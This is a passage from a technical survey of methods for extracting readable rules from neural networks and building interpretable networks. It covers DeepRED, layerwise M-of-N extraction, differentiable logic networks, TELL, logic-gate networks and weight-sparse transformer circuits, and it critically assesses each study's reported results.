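Without substitution, the same network takes 39 if-then rules with 78 conditions. A fourth layer of the same kind would bring the substituted list to 14,348,907 rules. Every neuron here meets the Krasnoyarsk limit of three inputs, so simple neurons don't prevent the growth. In real networks, neurons share inputs, and a program can delete many of the combinations as impossible or redundant, but the neurons usually have far more than three inputs.

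### DeepRED

In 2015 Jan Ruben Zilke, a master's student at the Technical University of Darmstadt, looked for a way to extract rules from networks with more than one hidden layer. Zilke reports in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* finding no method that anyone had tested on such networks. Among the promising older methods, only Craven and Shavlik's Trepan still had working code. Anyone who wanted to use another method had to program it first, which probably put people off even if the method was good.

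Zilke's program, DeepRED, extends a 2001 method by Sato and Tsukimoto from networks with one hidden layer to deeper networks. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen later published a shorter account in *DeepRED* (2016). The program runs the training examples through the network and records every neuron's output. It then uses C4.5 to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the outputs of the last hidden layer. For example, the tree might predict yes when neuron 2's output is above 0.5 and neuron 1's is at most 0.6.

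DeepRED then grows a tree to predict each of those conditions, one for "neuron 2 is above 0.5" and another for "neuron 1 is at most 0.6", using the outputs of the layer below. It repeats this layer by layer down to the inputs. Finally, it merges the rules by substitution, starting at the output. After each round it deletes impossible rules, such as those requiring an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2, and redundant conditions, such as "above 0.4" in a rule that also requires "above 0.5".

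DeepRED doesn't use the weights or need binarisation. A neuron can appear in the rules with several thresholds, and a neuron that no tree uses is left out. But trees are bad at some things neurons do easily. For example, a single neuron with weights of 1 and −1 can test whether one input is larger than another. C4.5 compares one input at a time with a fixed threshold, so in the worst case it needs a separate split for every training example to do the same test.

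Zilke also borrowed a way of pruning inputs from an earlier method, RxREN. This technique switches off inputs one at a time, measures accuracy without retraining the network, and discards the least important inputs until accuracy has fallen by a set amount, here 5% or 10%. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, it discarded 204 of the 784 pixels, and the error on test images rose from 4.67% to 4.95%.

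### What DeepRED extracted

Zilke tested DeepRED on five networks, varying the settings of C4.5, the amount of pruning and the number of examples. Each run could use up to 10,000 megabytes of memory and 24 hours on a computing cluster.

| Task | Neurons per layer, starting with the inputs | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or another digit | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
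| One letter of the alphabet or another | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Artificial I | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial II | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Parity (is an odd number of inputs 1?) | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Only 76 of the 141 runs finished. Every run that ran out of memory did so while merging rules, and all of these networks had just two hidden layers. One run on the digits produced 275,104 rules but ran out of time while calculating their fidelity.

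In eight of 13 comparisons, DeepRED finished only with input pruning, and no run on the digits finished without it. Pruning also shortened the rules in most cases, with no consistent loss of fidelity.

Zilke compared DeepRED with a pedagogical use of C4.5, which built a single tree for the whole network. DeepRED did better on the first artificial task, producing four rules with 12 conditions and a fidelity of about 93%, while the single tree needed 35 rules with 265 conditions to reach about 92%. The data for this task followed three rules that Zilke had written, and DeepRED's rules reflected two of them. It missed the third, which compares inputs 3, 4 and 5, because pruning had discarded inputs 4 and 5. On the second artificial task, whose rules suit a decision tree, the single tree was clearly better.

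The results on the digits are the strongest evidence against substituting rules down to the inputs. The single tree reached about 94% fidelity with eight conditions, while DeepRED needed 120,426 conditions to match it. DeepRED's only short alternative had one condition and 87% fidelity.

DeepRED did best on parity. Using 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted rules that matched the network on all the others, while the single tree did no better than guessing. But it needed 128 rules with eight conditions each, and Zilke and colleagues point out that no shorter list of if-then rules exists for this function. The network's own structure can be described much more briefly, with seven statements of the form "exactly one of these two is true" arranged in three stages, but substitution expanded these statements into 1,024 conditions.

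Zilke had also chosen the weights of the parity network by hand, so it was tidier than anything training would normally produce.

DeepRED did not require anyone to name neurons or choose the pruning order, so manual labour can't explain why so many runs failed or why the rules for the digits were unreadable.

### Retraining a network before extracting its rules

The Darmstadt group later used ordinary training on networks with the same layout as the parity network, and DeepRED no longer succeeded. *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2017) reports that rules extracted from part of the inputs were never more than 50% accurate on the rest. The hand-built network had few connections, whereas every neuron in the trained networks was connected to the whole layer below. Most of the trained networks' logic ended up in the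 first hidden layer, in rules that used most of the inputs.

The group therefore tried to make trained networks more like the hand-built one. They generated 19 random logical functions with 6 to 14 inputs, added the eight-input parity function, and trained a network with three hidden layers on each function until it made no errors. Because each network matched its function exactly, a rule set's accuracy on the function equalled its fidelity to the network.

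One pruning program first tried to remove connections whose neighbours were all still in place, so that no neuron would keep links to most of the layer above or below. It tried each connection once, retrained the network, and kept the change if accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. Unlike the Krasnoyarsk group's sensitivity indicators, this ranking did not take into account how much each connection mattered, which the program tested only by retraining.

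The other form, which they call polarisation, pushed neuron outputs towards two values. Their neurons used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve from −1 to 1. For each hidden neuron, let r be the average size of its output over all the examples, ignoring the sign. The program added this penalty to the loss:

0.99 × log(0.99/r) + 0.01 × log(0.01/(1 − r))

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.64 when r is 0.5, 0.07 when r is 0.9, and zero when r is 0.99. The program gradually increased the strength of the penalty and stopped when accuracy began to fall. The weights could take any value and only the outputs had to be nearly binary, whereas C-MLP2LN had used penalties to push weights towards fixed values.

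Pruning connections conflicted with keeping neuron outputs close to −1 or 1. Pruning alone removed a large share of the connections, but the remaining neurons' outputs then spread over more of the range between −1 and 1, apparently because each neuron had to carry more information. Polarising the outputs first and keeping the penalty during pruning left them close to −1 or 1, but the program could remove far fewer connections.

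When every input combination was available for extraction and C4.5 could choose its own thresholds, neither pruning nor polarisation changed the rules' accuracy significantly. Both made the rules between layers much more compact. The group then limited each neuron to one threshold, at zero, so that it would have a single meaning. This clearly reduced accuracy for networks that had only been pruned, but not for those that had also been polarised.

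One of the functions is true if x₁, x₃ and x₅ are all true, or if x₂ is true and x₀, x₃, x₄ and x₅ are all false. The rules from the original network reproduce this function exactly but contain 43 conditions across the layers. One hidden neuron needs five alternative rules with 16 conditions. After polarisation and pruning, the full set of rules contains 16 conditions, and no neuron in the first hidden layer needs more than two conditions. Substituting these rules down to the inputs gives the original two rules, so substitution can also shorten a description when the neurons are simple and the function is short.

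González and colleagues also extracted rules using only some of the input combinations and tested them on the others. With a quarter of the combinations, rules from the pruned networks outperformed C4.5 trained directly on the same quarter for 16 of the 20 functions. Rules from networks without retraining did not differ significantly from C4.5's in performance. But the networks had an advantage because they had already been trained and retrained on every combination. The experiment therefore shows that extraction can use few examples to recover what a network has learned, but not that training and extraction together learn better than C4.5 from few examples.

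The method still failed on parity, the problem that had prompted the study. None of the retrained versions gave rules that were more than about 50% accurate on unseen inputs.

### Image networks, one layer at a time

Substitution also passes errors upwards. If a layer has 128 neurons and the rule for each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 128 are right is about 28%, assuming independent errors. The next layer's rules are then applied to partly wrong inputs, though not every mistake changes the final answer.

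Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, avoided this problem by testing each layer separately. They applied each layer's rules to the network's actual values from the layer below, so errors in one layer's rules couldn't affect the next. Their networks were convolutional, a type common in image recognition. Each neuron in the early layers of such a network covers a small patch of the image, and neurons for different patches share the same weights.

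They returned to M-of-N rules. For each neuron, the program chooses a threshold that divides its output into "on" and "off", and does the same for its inputs. Like Alexander and Mozer's program, it considers only rules about the inputs with the largest weights, "at least M of the top N", so the number of candidates grows with the square of the number of inputs. The best rule is the one with the lowest value of

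L = E + βC

where E is the share of examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree, C is a measure of the rule's length, and β sets how much length counts. To calculate C, the program counts the conditions after writing the rule out in full. "At least three of six" becomes 20 rules with three conditions each, or 60 conditions. C is the logarithm of this count, divided by its largest possible value for that number of inputs.

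*Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* (Odense, 2019) works through one neuron from a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The neuron covers a patch of 25 pixels.

| Rule | Conditions written out | Error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 6 | 60 | 6.1% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 12 | 7.7% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 6 | 10.0% |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 33.0% |

Shortening the rule reduces its accuracy only slightly until the rule is down to one pixel. Even the best rule is wrong about this neuron 6% of the time.

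The main experiment used three networks trained on handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a third layer of 128 neurons, and a final layer that gives a probability for each digit. The first network used ReLU neurons, which output zero if the sum of their inputs is negative and the sum otherwise. The second used the hyperbolic tangent in its convolutional layers, which allowed much shorter rules for the first three layers with little loss of accuracy. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest this is because the curve flattens at both ends, so fewer inputs make a marginal difference.

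In both networks the third layer was the hardest to describe, and longer rules did not solve the problem. Its neurons seemed to have many inputs that were individually too weak to include in a rule but together had a large effect. The final layer was by far the easiest to describe. The next table shows how often the final layer's rules agreed with the network for the digits and two other sets of images, with the length score C in brackets.

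| Images | No penalty for length (β = 0) | Small penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of 40 people | 100% (0.03) | 99.9% (0.024) |
| Digits | 99.6% (0.70) | 98.7% (0.06) |
| Clothing | 99.3% (0.28) | 98.8% (0.06) |

These figures are less impressive than they look. If an output neuron is on only for its own class, a rule that always outputs "off" would be right about 90% of the time for ten digits and 97.5% for 40 faces. The short rules also refer to neurons in the third layer, which have no good rules of their own.

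The final layer can also be hard to describe with rules. In the third network, the first three layers learned to reproduce the images before the final layer learned to classify them. This made the third layer easier to describe, but no rules of any length described the final layer accurately.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez checked whether a better search might have found better rules by comparing theirs with those of CORELS, a slower program that is guaranteed to find the best rules of a given kind. On a small network for rating used cars, their rules for the first layer were 90.3% accurate, compared with 93.4% for CORELS rules of similar length. In the second layer, the difference was less than one percentage point. Their search therefore seems adequate for small networks, but CORELS was too slow to check the larger ones.

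Although a method was available, Odense did not build a complete set of rules for any of the image networks, because the least accurate layer would have limited the rules' accuracy. Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction "may be impossible" as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, but that it can explain parts of a network.

Binary networks avoid one source of error, because their hidden neurons have only two outputs and need no thresholds. *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (2021) reports that rules extracted from inside such networks approximated them better than rules extracted by treating them as black boxes. The rules also yielded pictures of the patterns the network had learned, though the paper stresses that explaining individual classifications is not its aim.

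### Keeping the layers or skipping them

Recent studies mostly try to keep the rules from multiplying. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) grows a tree for each condition, much as DeepRED does, but leaves out the final substitution. It stores the rules for each layer as a logic program, and a solver works out the answer for a given input. In the 13-neuron example, it would keep the 39 rules instead of expanding them to 2,187.

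Trieu and Son's worked example is a network for "exactly one of two inputs is true", with four neurons in its first hidden layer and two in its second. Under the top two rules of the program, the answer is no if the first neuron in the second hidden layer is at or below −0.372, and yes otherwise. The rules are easy to follow, but the reader still has to work out what that neuron represents. Trieu and Son tested the method on only two synthetic datasets.

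The other option is to skip layers. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) choose a single hidden layer and look for the neurons whose outputs best separate one class from the others. Each of these neurons becomes a yes-or-no condition, and a decision tree combines the conditions into short rules for the class. A second step works out which inputs switch each neuron on. The method has two steps regardless of the number of layers, so the number of rules no longer multiplies with depth.

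They compared this with C5.0, the successor to C4.5, and with two other methods, ECLAIRE (2021) and CGXPLAIN (2023), which they describe as extracting rules layer by layer. These are the results on MAGIC, a set of telescope data:

| Method | Rules | Fidelity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 58 | 85.4% | 2 seconds |
| ECLAIRE | 392 | 87.4% | 240 seconds |
| CGXPLAIN | 7 | 91.5% | 45 seconds |
| NEUROLOGIC | 6 | 90.8% | 17 seconds |

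CGXPLAIN produced seven rules, which shows that a method can examine hidden layers without producing hundreds of rules. Hidden neurons were also useful on an artificial "exclusive or" task, where C5.0 had a fidelity of 53% and the other three methods had 90–92%.

Geng and colleagues also claim that their rules are much shorter than those from older methods, but their figures for length are doubtful. They report that ECLAIRE's rules for MAGIC average 1,513 conditions each. Each example in MAGIC has only ten measurements, so a rule needs at most twenty conditions, an upper and a lower limit for each measurement. The figure is probably the total for all 392 rules, which would be about four conditions per rule.

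A third group of researchers ignores the layers. Alsowail and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate two networks, one for breast cancer and one for diabetes. The breast cancer tree gave 14 rules. To see which ones mattered, they tested 469 versions with one, two or three rules removed. The shortest selection had four rules and was 92% accurate. The diabetes tree gave 31 rules with 72% accuracy, and a selection of eight reached 73%, compared with 77% for the network. This approach takes no more work for a deeper network, but the rules don't show what the hidden neurons do.

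Only small networks have yielded complete rules built up through the layers. Among the networks in these studies whose size was reported, the largest to yield such rules was Zilke's digit recogniser, which had 7,900 connections before pruning and 15 hidden neurons. The deepest was the hand-built parity network, which had 20 neurons across five hidden layers.

Geng and colleagues applied their method to a much larger network, the six-layer language model DistilBERT, which they used to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. To interpret a hidden neuron, they masked a keyword in a tweet and checked whether the neuron switched off. The resulting rules connect keywords to neurons in one chosen layer, and those neurons to an emotion, but don't describe the computation in between.

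## Networks built from logic operations

The methods so far extract rules from neurons that add up weighted inputs. Researchers can instead build a network from logical operations such as "and" and "or", which leaves little to extract after training.

Towell and Shavlik's networks also began as logical rules, but training could then change their weights freely. The M-of-N algorithm still extracted rules that closely matched the trained networks, so *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) goes too far in claiming that the knowledge could not be extracted after training. Extraction would be simpler, though, if the network still consisted of logic operations when training ended.

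*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) describes a network built from logic operations. Its first layer turns each measurement into yes-or-no conditions, such as "temperature above 38 °C". In the next layers, each neuron applies one logical operation to two inputs. The last layer counts the rules in favour of each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest count.

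### Making logic smooth enough to train

Gradient descent can't choose between "and" and "or" directly, because there are no intermediate values between them. Yue and Jha therefore use a smooth version of every choice during training.

Each threshold condition becomes a sigmoid, as in C-MLP2LN. Measurements are scaled from 0 to 1, and the condition "x is above b" becomes 1/(1 + e^(−s(x − b))). Training adjusts the threshold b and the steepness s, which starts at 2. Each measurement gets four or six thresholds. If training moves a threshold below 0 or above 1, its condition is always true or always false and becomes redundant.

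Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible operations. Each has a formula that also works for values between 0 and 1:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |
| exactly one of a and b | a + b − 2ab |

During training, a neuron's output is a weighted average of the results of the candidate operations. Its two inputs are likewise weighted averages of the previous layer's outputs. Training alternates between adjusting the thresholds and operations with the connections fixed, and adjusting the connections with everything else fixed.

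### One neuron from soft to fixed

Consider an invented neuron that can use three conditions: fever, a high white-cell count and a rash. The patient has the first two.

In the first phase, the neuron's inputs are fever and the white-cell count. The thresholds are still soft, so the inputs are 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 1 and 1. "And" gives 0.72, "or" gives 0.98 and "exactly one" gives 0.26. If their shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is

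0.7 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.726

In the second phase, the operation is "and", the operation with the largest share, and the three conditions have the values 1, 1 and 0. The connections are now soft:

| | Share of fever | Share of white cells | Share of rash | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Second input | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The output is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. After training, the program keeps only the option with the largest share in each case. The neuron becomes "fever and a high white-cell count", and its output for this patient is 1.

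Fixing the choices does little harm here because one option clearly has the largest share in each. But suppose the shares were 0.4 for "and", 0.35 for "or" and 0.25 for "exactly one". With one true input, the soft neuron would output 0.6, and fixing it to "and" would change that to 0. Rounding weights carries the same risk. Yue and Jha found that the loss is usually small because most neurons settle on one option. During training, they also use the fixed choices to compute the network's outputs, and use the soft versions only to work out which way to adjust the shares.

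Finally, an algebra program simplifies the logical expressions.

### Accuracy and size on 20 datasets

Yue and Jha tested the method on 20 tabular datasets, each with 271 to 20,000 examples and at most 67 inputs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class, so always choosing the more common of two classes scores 50%. The operations in the table include comparisons, logical operations and the final counting.

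| Data | Logic network | Ordinary network | Decision tree | Operations in the logic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 320 |
| Diabetes | 88.0% | 78.7% | 85.6% | 44 |
| Stroke | 76.2% | 62.3% | 73.4% | 40 |
| Liver disease | 66.5% | 69.1% | 63.9% | 39 |
| Satellite images | 86.4% | 89.0% | 79.5% | 422 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 69.1% | 94.7% | 39.7% | 189 |
| **Average of all 20** | **77.9%** | **76.9%** | **71.9%** | **141** |

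The logic networks beat ordinary networks on 13 datasets, lost on six and tied on one. They had the best average rank of the eight methods tested. They needed between about 110 and 16,000 times fewer basic hardware operations than the ordinary networks.

The logic networks were also larger than the decision trees on every dataset. On the mushroom dataset, they used an average of 320 operations, which is more than the task requires, since C-MLP2LN and the SSV decision tree each classified all the mushrooms with four rules. Training does not reward short descriptions, although the simplification at the end helps shorten them.

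### Reading one patient's diagnosis

Yue and Jha offer only diagrams as evidence that the networks are interpretable. One shows a network for cirrhosis that uses ten of the 15 available features and has a balanced accuracy of 59.3% on three classes. A reader can trace its logic, but no single rule decides the answer, because the network counts the rules satisfied for each class and picks the class with the most.

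In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) trace a network's diagnosis of one patient with hepatitis C. The network, which uses four of 12 features and has a balanced accuracy of 93.6%, produced eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". They explain the diagnosis by listing the conditions behind the eight votes: the enzyme ALP is above about 40.6, AST is at or below about 55 and GGT is at or below about 36.

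That explanation leaves out the seven opposing votes, so a doctor would not learn how close the decision was. It is also medically odd, since liver damage usually raises AST and GGT. An advantage of readable models is that a doctor who checks the explanation can see this and object, but neither paper tested whether doctors or anyone else could follow the diagrams or find mistakes in them.

### Imitating an ordinary network

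Suh and Jha also tried to make logic networks more accurate by training them both to give the correct answers and to imitate an ordinary network. The logic network then acts as a surrogate for the ordinary one, as decision trees did in the pedagogical methods. However, they did not report fidelity.

The study tested four versions on the same 20 datasets and emphasises the best result for each dataset, including a gain of 15.6 percentage points on liver disease. Choosing the best of four after the test makes imitation look more helpful than it is. The version that imitated throughout training and tuned all its settings together improved on the original logic network for ten datasets, did worse on eight and tied on two. The liver disease gain was also measured from a low baseline of 59.4%, compared with an average of 66.5% in the 2024 paper.

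The new figures for ordinary networks are much higher than the old ones. Ordinary networks now beat the original logic networks on 18 of the 20 datasets, up from six in 2024. Part of the reason may be that Suh and Jha enlarged the ordinary networks until they did better. But the 94.9% figure for the stroke dataset looks suspicious. About 95% of the people in that dataset had no stroke, so a network could reach this figure in ordinary accuracy by never predicting one. If the column mixes the two measures, it can't show which kind of network is better.

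### Numbers and signals over time

In 2025 the design's inventors extended it to two other kinds of problem. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression*, Yue and Jha (2025) used it to predict quantities, such as house prices, on 15 datasets. The logic networks explained an average of 81.0% of the variation, about the same as ordinary networks (80.8%) but less than XGBoost (85.2%), which combines many decision trees. The last layer multiplies each rule's output by a decimal coefficient and adds up the results. Each rule is still logical, but a reader has to do this arithmetic to get the prediction.

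Yue and Jha (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification*, used logic networks to classify signals that vary over time, on 51 datasets. They summarised each signal with standard statistics, using at most about 40 because training is slow. With the largest set of statistics, logic networks ranked first among the nine general-purpose methods compared when each method was scored on its best run out of ten, with a balanced accuracy of 81.1%. Their average over the ten runs was 78.7%, behind two older methods, support vector machines (79.5%) and random forests (79.2%).

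Picking the run with the best test result favours methods whose results vary widely. Yue and Jha found that logic networks needed at least seven runs to outperform the methods they were compared with, which they attribute to training getting stuck in poor solutions. So a method that builds rules in from the start can still produce different rules on each run. Neither paper included a test with readers.

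### TELL and weights that cannot be negative

*Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) describes TELL, a design that keeps the ordinary weighted sum but allows no negative weights. The bias can take any value. The inputs are 0 or 1, and switching one on never lowers a neuron's sum, which makes the neuron monotonic.

Monotonic neurons are easier to turn into rules. If A and B are enough to switch the neuron on, no other input can switch it off, so the rule needs to include only A and B. To allow rules with "not A", the program adds a second input that is 1 whenever A is 0.

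Each weight is the product of two positive factors. The first is a gate between 0 and 1, and the second sets the scale. A penalty closes unneeded gates, much as the penalties in the mushroom network removed connections. Partway through training, the program also deletes the smallest weights.

The search for rules is the old subset search with the weights sorted, largest first. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) gives an example with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5, so the active weights must add up to more than 2.5:

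1. The first input contributes 5, which is enough. The search records it as a rule and tries no larger set that contains it.
2. The second input contributes 2, which is too little. Adding the third makes 4, which is enough.
3. The third input alone contributes 2, which is too little.

The rule is "the first input, or both the second and the third". Starting with the small weights would have produced "the second and the first" as a rule, although the first input is enough on its own. Adding inputs in descending order of weight prevents this, because the last input added always has the smallest weight in the set. If the set fails without that input, removing any other input would also make it fail.

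The seven-input neuron from the DNA section has no negative weights, so the same search works on it. The search finds the same ten rules by checking 55 sets of inputs instead of all 127. The number of sets still grows exponentially in the worst case, so TELL depends on training to leave few connections.

### How faithful TELL's rules are

Ragno and colleagues first tested TELL on artificial data with a known rule: x₁ is above 0.5, and either x₂ is above 0.2 or x₃ is above 0.7. TELL's best run recovered the rule with thresholds of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. The comparison was with four logic-explained networks, whose rules come from a table of inputs and outputs after training. The best runs of these networks produced only "x₁ is above 0.5".

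The next table compares TELL with the same four methods on real data. Fidelity here is an F1 score, which takes into account both missed and false matches between the rules and the network.

| Task | TELL's accuracy | TELL's fidelity | Best rival's fidelity | Decision tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 79.3% | 96.2% | 91.2% | 76.5% |
| Principles of democracy in different countries | 92.5% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 84.9% |
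| Even or odd handwritten digit | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Species of bird | 92.4% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 80.6% |

TELL's rules describe each output exactly, but their fidelity can still fall below 100%. The rules show which outputs are on, while the network's prediction is the class with the highest output. If two outputs are on, the rules don't show which is higher.

The image results are a limited test because a separate network processes the pictures first. For the digits, an ordinary image network identifies each digit, and TELL only has to learn which digits are even. For the birds, another image network detects features such as the colour of the head. The rules link those features to species but do not explain how the network found them in the picture.

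In a harder version, TELL received 768 visual patterns that an image network called PIP-Net had learned without labels. Its accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 84.8% for PIP-Net, and extracting the rules took about a minute. Ragno and colleagues warn that complex data could produce many rules and long waits. They report rule length only for the artificial task and did not test the rules on readers, so the fidelity figures don't show whether a person could read the rules for the other tasks.

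Later work applied TELL to graph neural networks, which classify objects made of linked parts, such as molecules. Ragno's *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic* used a TELL layer to approximate such a network's decisions, so the layer is again a surrogate. Ragno's *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also presented a graph network that derives rules for its own decisions.

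### Discrete but unreadable

Other researchers use equally simple operations to make networks fast. Some binarise both the weights and the neuron outputs, which lets the hardware replace multiplication with operations that take less compute. But a neuron may still have hundreds of inputs, and its rule is then even less informative than "at least ten of twenty". Yue and Jha note that such methods compress black-box models without automatically making them easier to interpret.

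Logic-gate networks avoid that problem because each neuron has only two inputs. Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced them in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), and Yue and Jha borrowed their weighted average of 16 operations from that paper. In the original design, the connections are random and fixed, and training chooses only the operations. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that these networks can classify over a million images of digits per second on one processor core.

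Every gate meets the Krasnoyarsk limit of three inputs, but there are far too many gates for a person to follow. Brändle and colleagues used 384,000 gates in six layers of 64,000. One gate in the last layer can depend on 64 inputs through 63 gates. With ten classes, the score for each class is the sum of the outputs of 6,400 such gates. A person can understand any one of these gates without knowing why the network chose a 3 instead of an 8.

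Harder tasks need even more gates. On artificial data with up to 2,000 classes, a network with about 1.5 million gates did better than an ordinary one. On small photographs from the ImageNet collection, it came close to an ordinary network with up to 100 classes but did worse with more. Brändle and colleagues suspect that 64 inputs per output gate are too few when each picture has 9,216. More layers would connect each gate to more of the picture but also make its formula longer.

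Work in this direction has continued in 2026. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* is about logic-gate networks for hardware, and *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* groups gates into small trees that scan an image patch by patch.

Yue and Jha's networks are readable when training and simplification leave only a few dozen operations, which doesn't always happen. On pancreatic cancer data, their 2024 networks averaged 59 operations. The version Suh and Jha trained without imitation has 3,043 operations for the same task and a balanced accuracy of 56%, little better than guessing.

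## Language models trained with few connections

Like the larger logic-gate networks, language models have far too many parts for a person to read one by one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with very few connections, then looked for the handful of connections that a model needs for one simple task.

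### Transformers and circuits

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For each token in the text it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel, and most of the OpenAI models have 2,048 of them. The layers take turns reading from these channels and adding their results back, and they come in two kinds:

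- An MLP layer is an ordinary hidden layer of neurons, which works on each token separately.
- An attention layer moves information between tokens. In each of its "heads", the current token has a query, and the tokens up to that point have keys and values. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies.

A circuit is the part of the model that carries out a particular task. Gao and colleagues describe it as nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a single number in a query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

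### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary "dense" model, almost every weight is non-zero. To train a sparse model, the program updates all the weights at each training step as usual, then keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

The program chooses which weights to set to zero by size alone. A bad choice does less damage here than in the Krasnoyarsk procedure, because the program keeps calculating updates for the weights it has set to zero, and a weight returns if its update is large enough. The program also avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four non-zero weights, since neurons with too few tend to stop responding to any input.

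The models were trained on Python code written by larger language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Most had eight layers and could process 256 tokens at a time.

### Pruning the model for one task

The group wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, to match the one that opened it. Another is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string.

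For each task, a second program looks for the smallest circuit that still does well enough. It gives every node a switch, and searches for the switch settings that minimise

task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

If λ is 0.0001, the group's starting value, a node has to lower the loss by more than 0.0001 to be worth keeping. Because a switch is a step function, the program uses the slope of a sigmoid instead when calculating which way to adjust the settings. A node that is off always outputs its average over the training text rather than zero.

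Unlike the earlier pruning procedures, this one keeps the remaining weights unchanged, apart from rescaling the final output. The target loss is usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer if every prompt is equally hard.

Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, similar to the Krasnoyarsk sensitivity indicators. This produced much larger circuits at every level of loss. However, they used the ranking only to select the top nodes, while the Krasnoyarsk program recalculated its indicators as it went along.

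They tested whether each circuit was sufficient for the task by keeping only the circuit and fixing everything else at its average, a condition the pruning program enforces. They also removed only the circuit to test whether it was necessary, and the rest of the model became much worse at the task, although the circuit was a tiny fraction of the nodes.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in two steps.

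First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. One, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other, a quote classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

A head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is nearly constant, so it attends to a quotation mark whatever the string contains. It copies the mark's type to the last token, where the model has to close the string.

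As an example with invented numbers, suppose the opening mark is one of ten tokens and matches the query with a score of 5, while the other nine score 0. The head gives each token a share proportional to e raised to its score, so the opening mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%. If the classifier is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for anything else, the head outputs about 0.94 or −0.94, depending on the mark. A positive output raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative one that of a single mark.

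The four main components of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. The others matter for other tasks. On ordinary code, only some of the nodes keep exactly the meaning they have here.

### A circuit that predicts the model's mistakes

The circuit for closing lists is more informative, because the model uses a different rule from the one a programmer would. A flat list such as [1, 2] ends in one bracket, and the last row of a nested list ends in two. The model averages a "bracket detector" over all the tokens so far, and a second head tests whether the average is above a threshold, whereas a programmer would count the brackets that are still open.

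Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list reaches 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistakenly close it as a flat list.

Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full, unpruned model makes this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake in the sparse model by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. A correct prediction about inputs that nobody used to find a circuit is better evidence for it than a low loss on the task it came from.

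The drawing simplifies this circuit, partly because the group merged some redundant parts by hand. The main components have 283 connections to the rest of the model, with another 1,217 from parts that the description leaves out. The group doubts that anyone could trace such a circuit without already knowing the task.

### Smaller circuits, at a price

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as a dense model of the same ability. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units designed for solid blocks of numbers, and these units process scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues think better software would narrow the gap but not close it, and they expect that sparse models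 will probably never match the most capable models.

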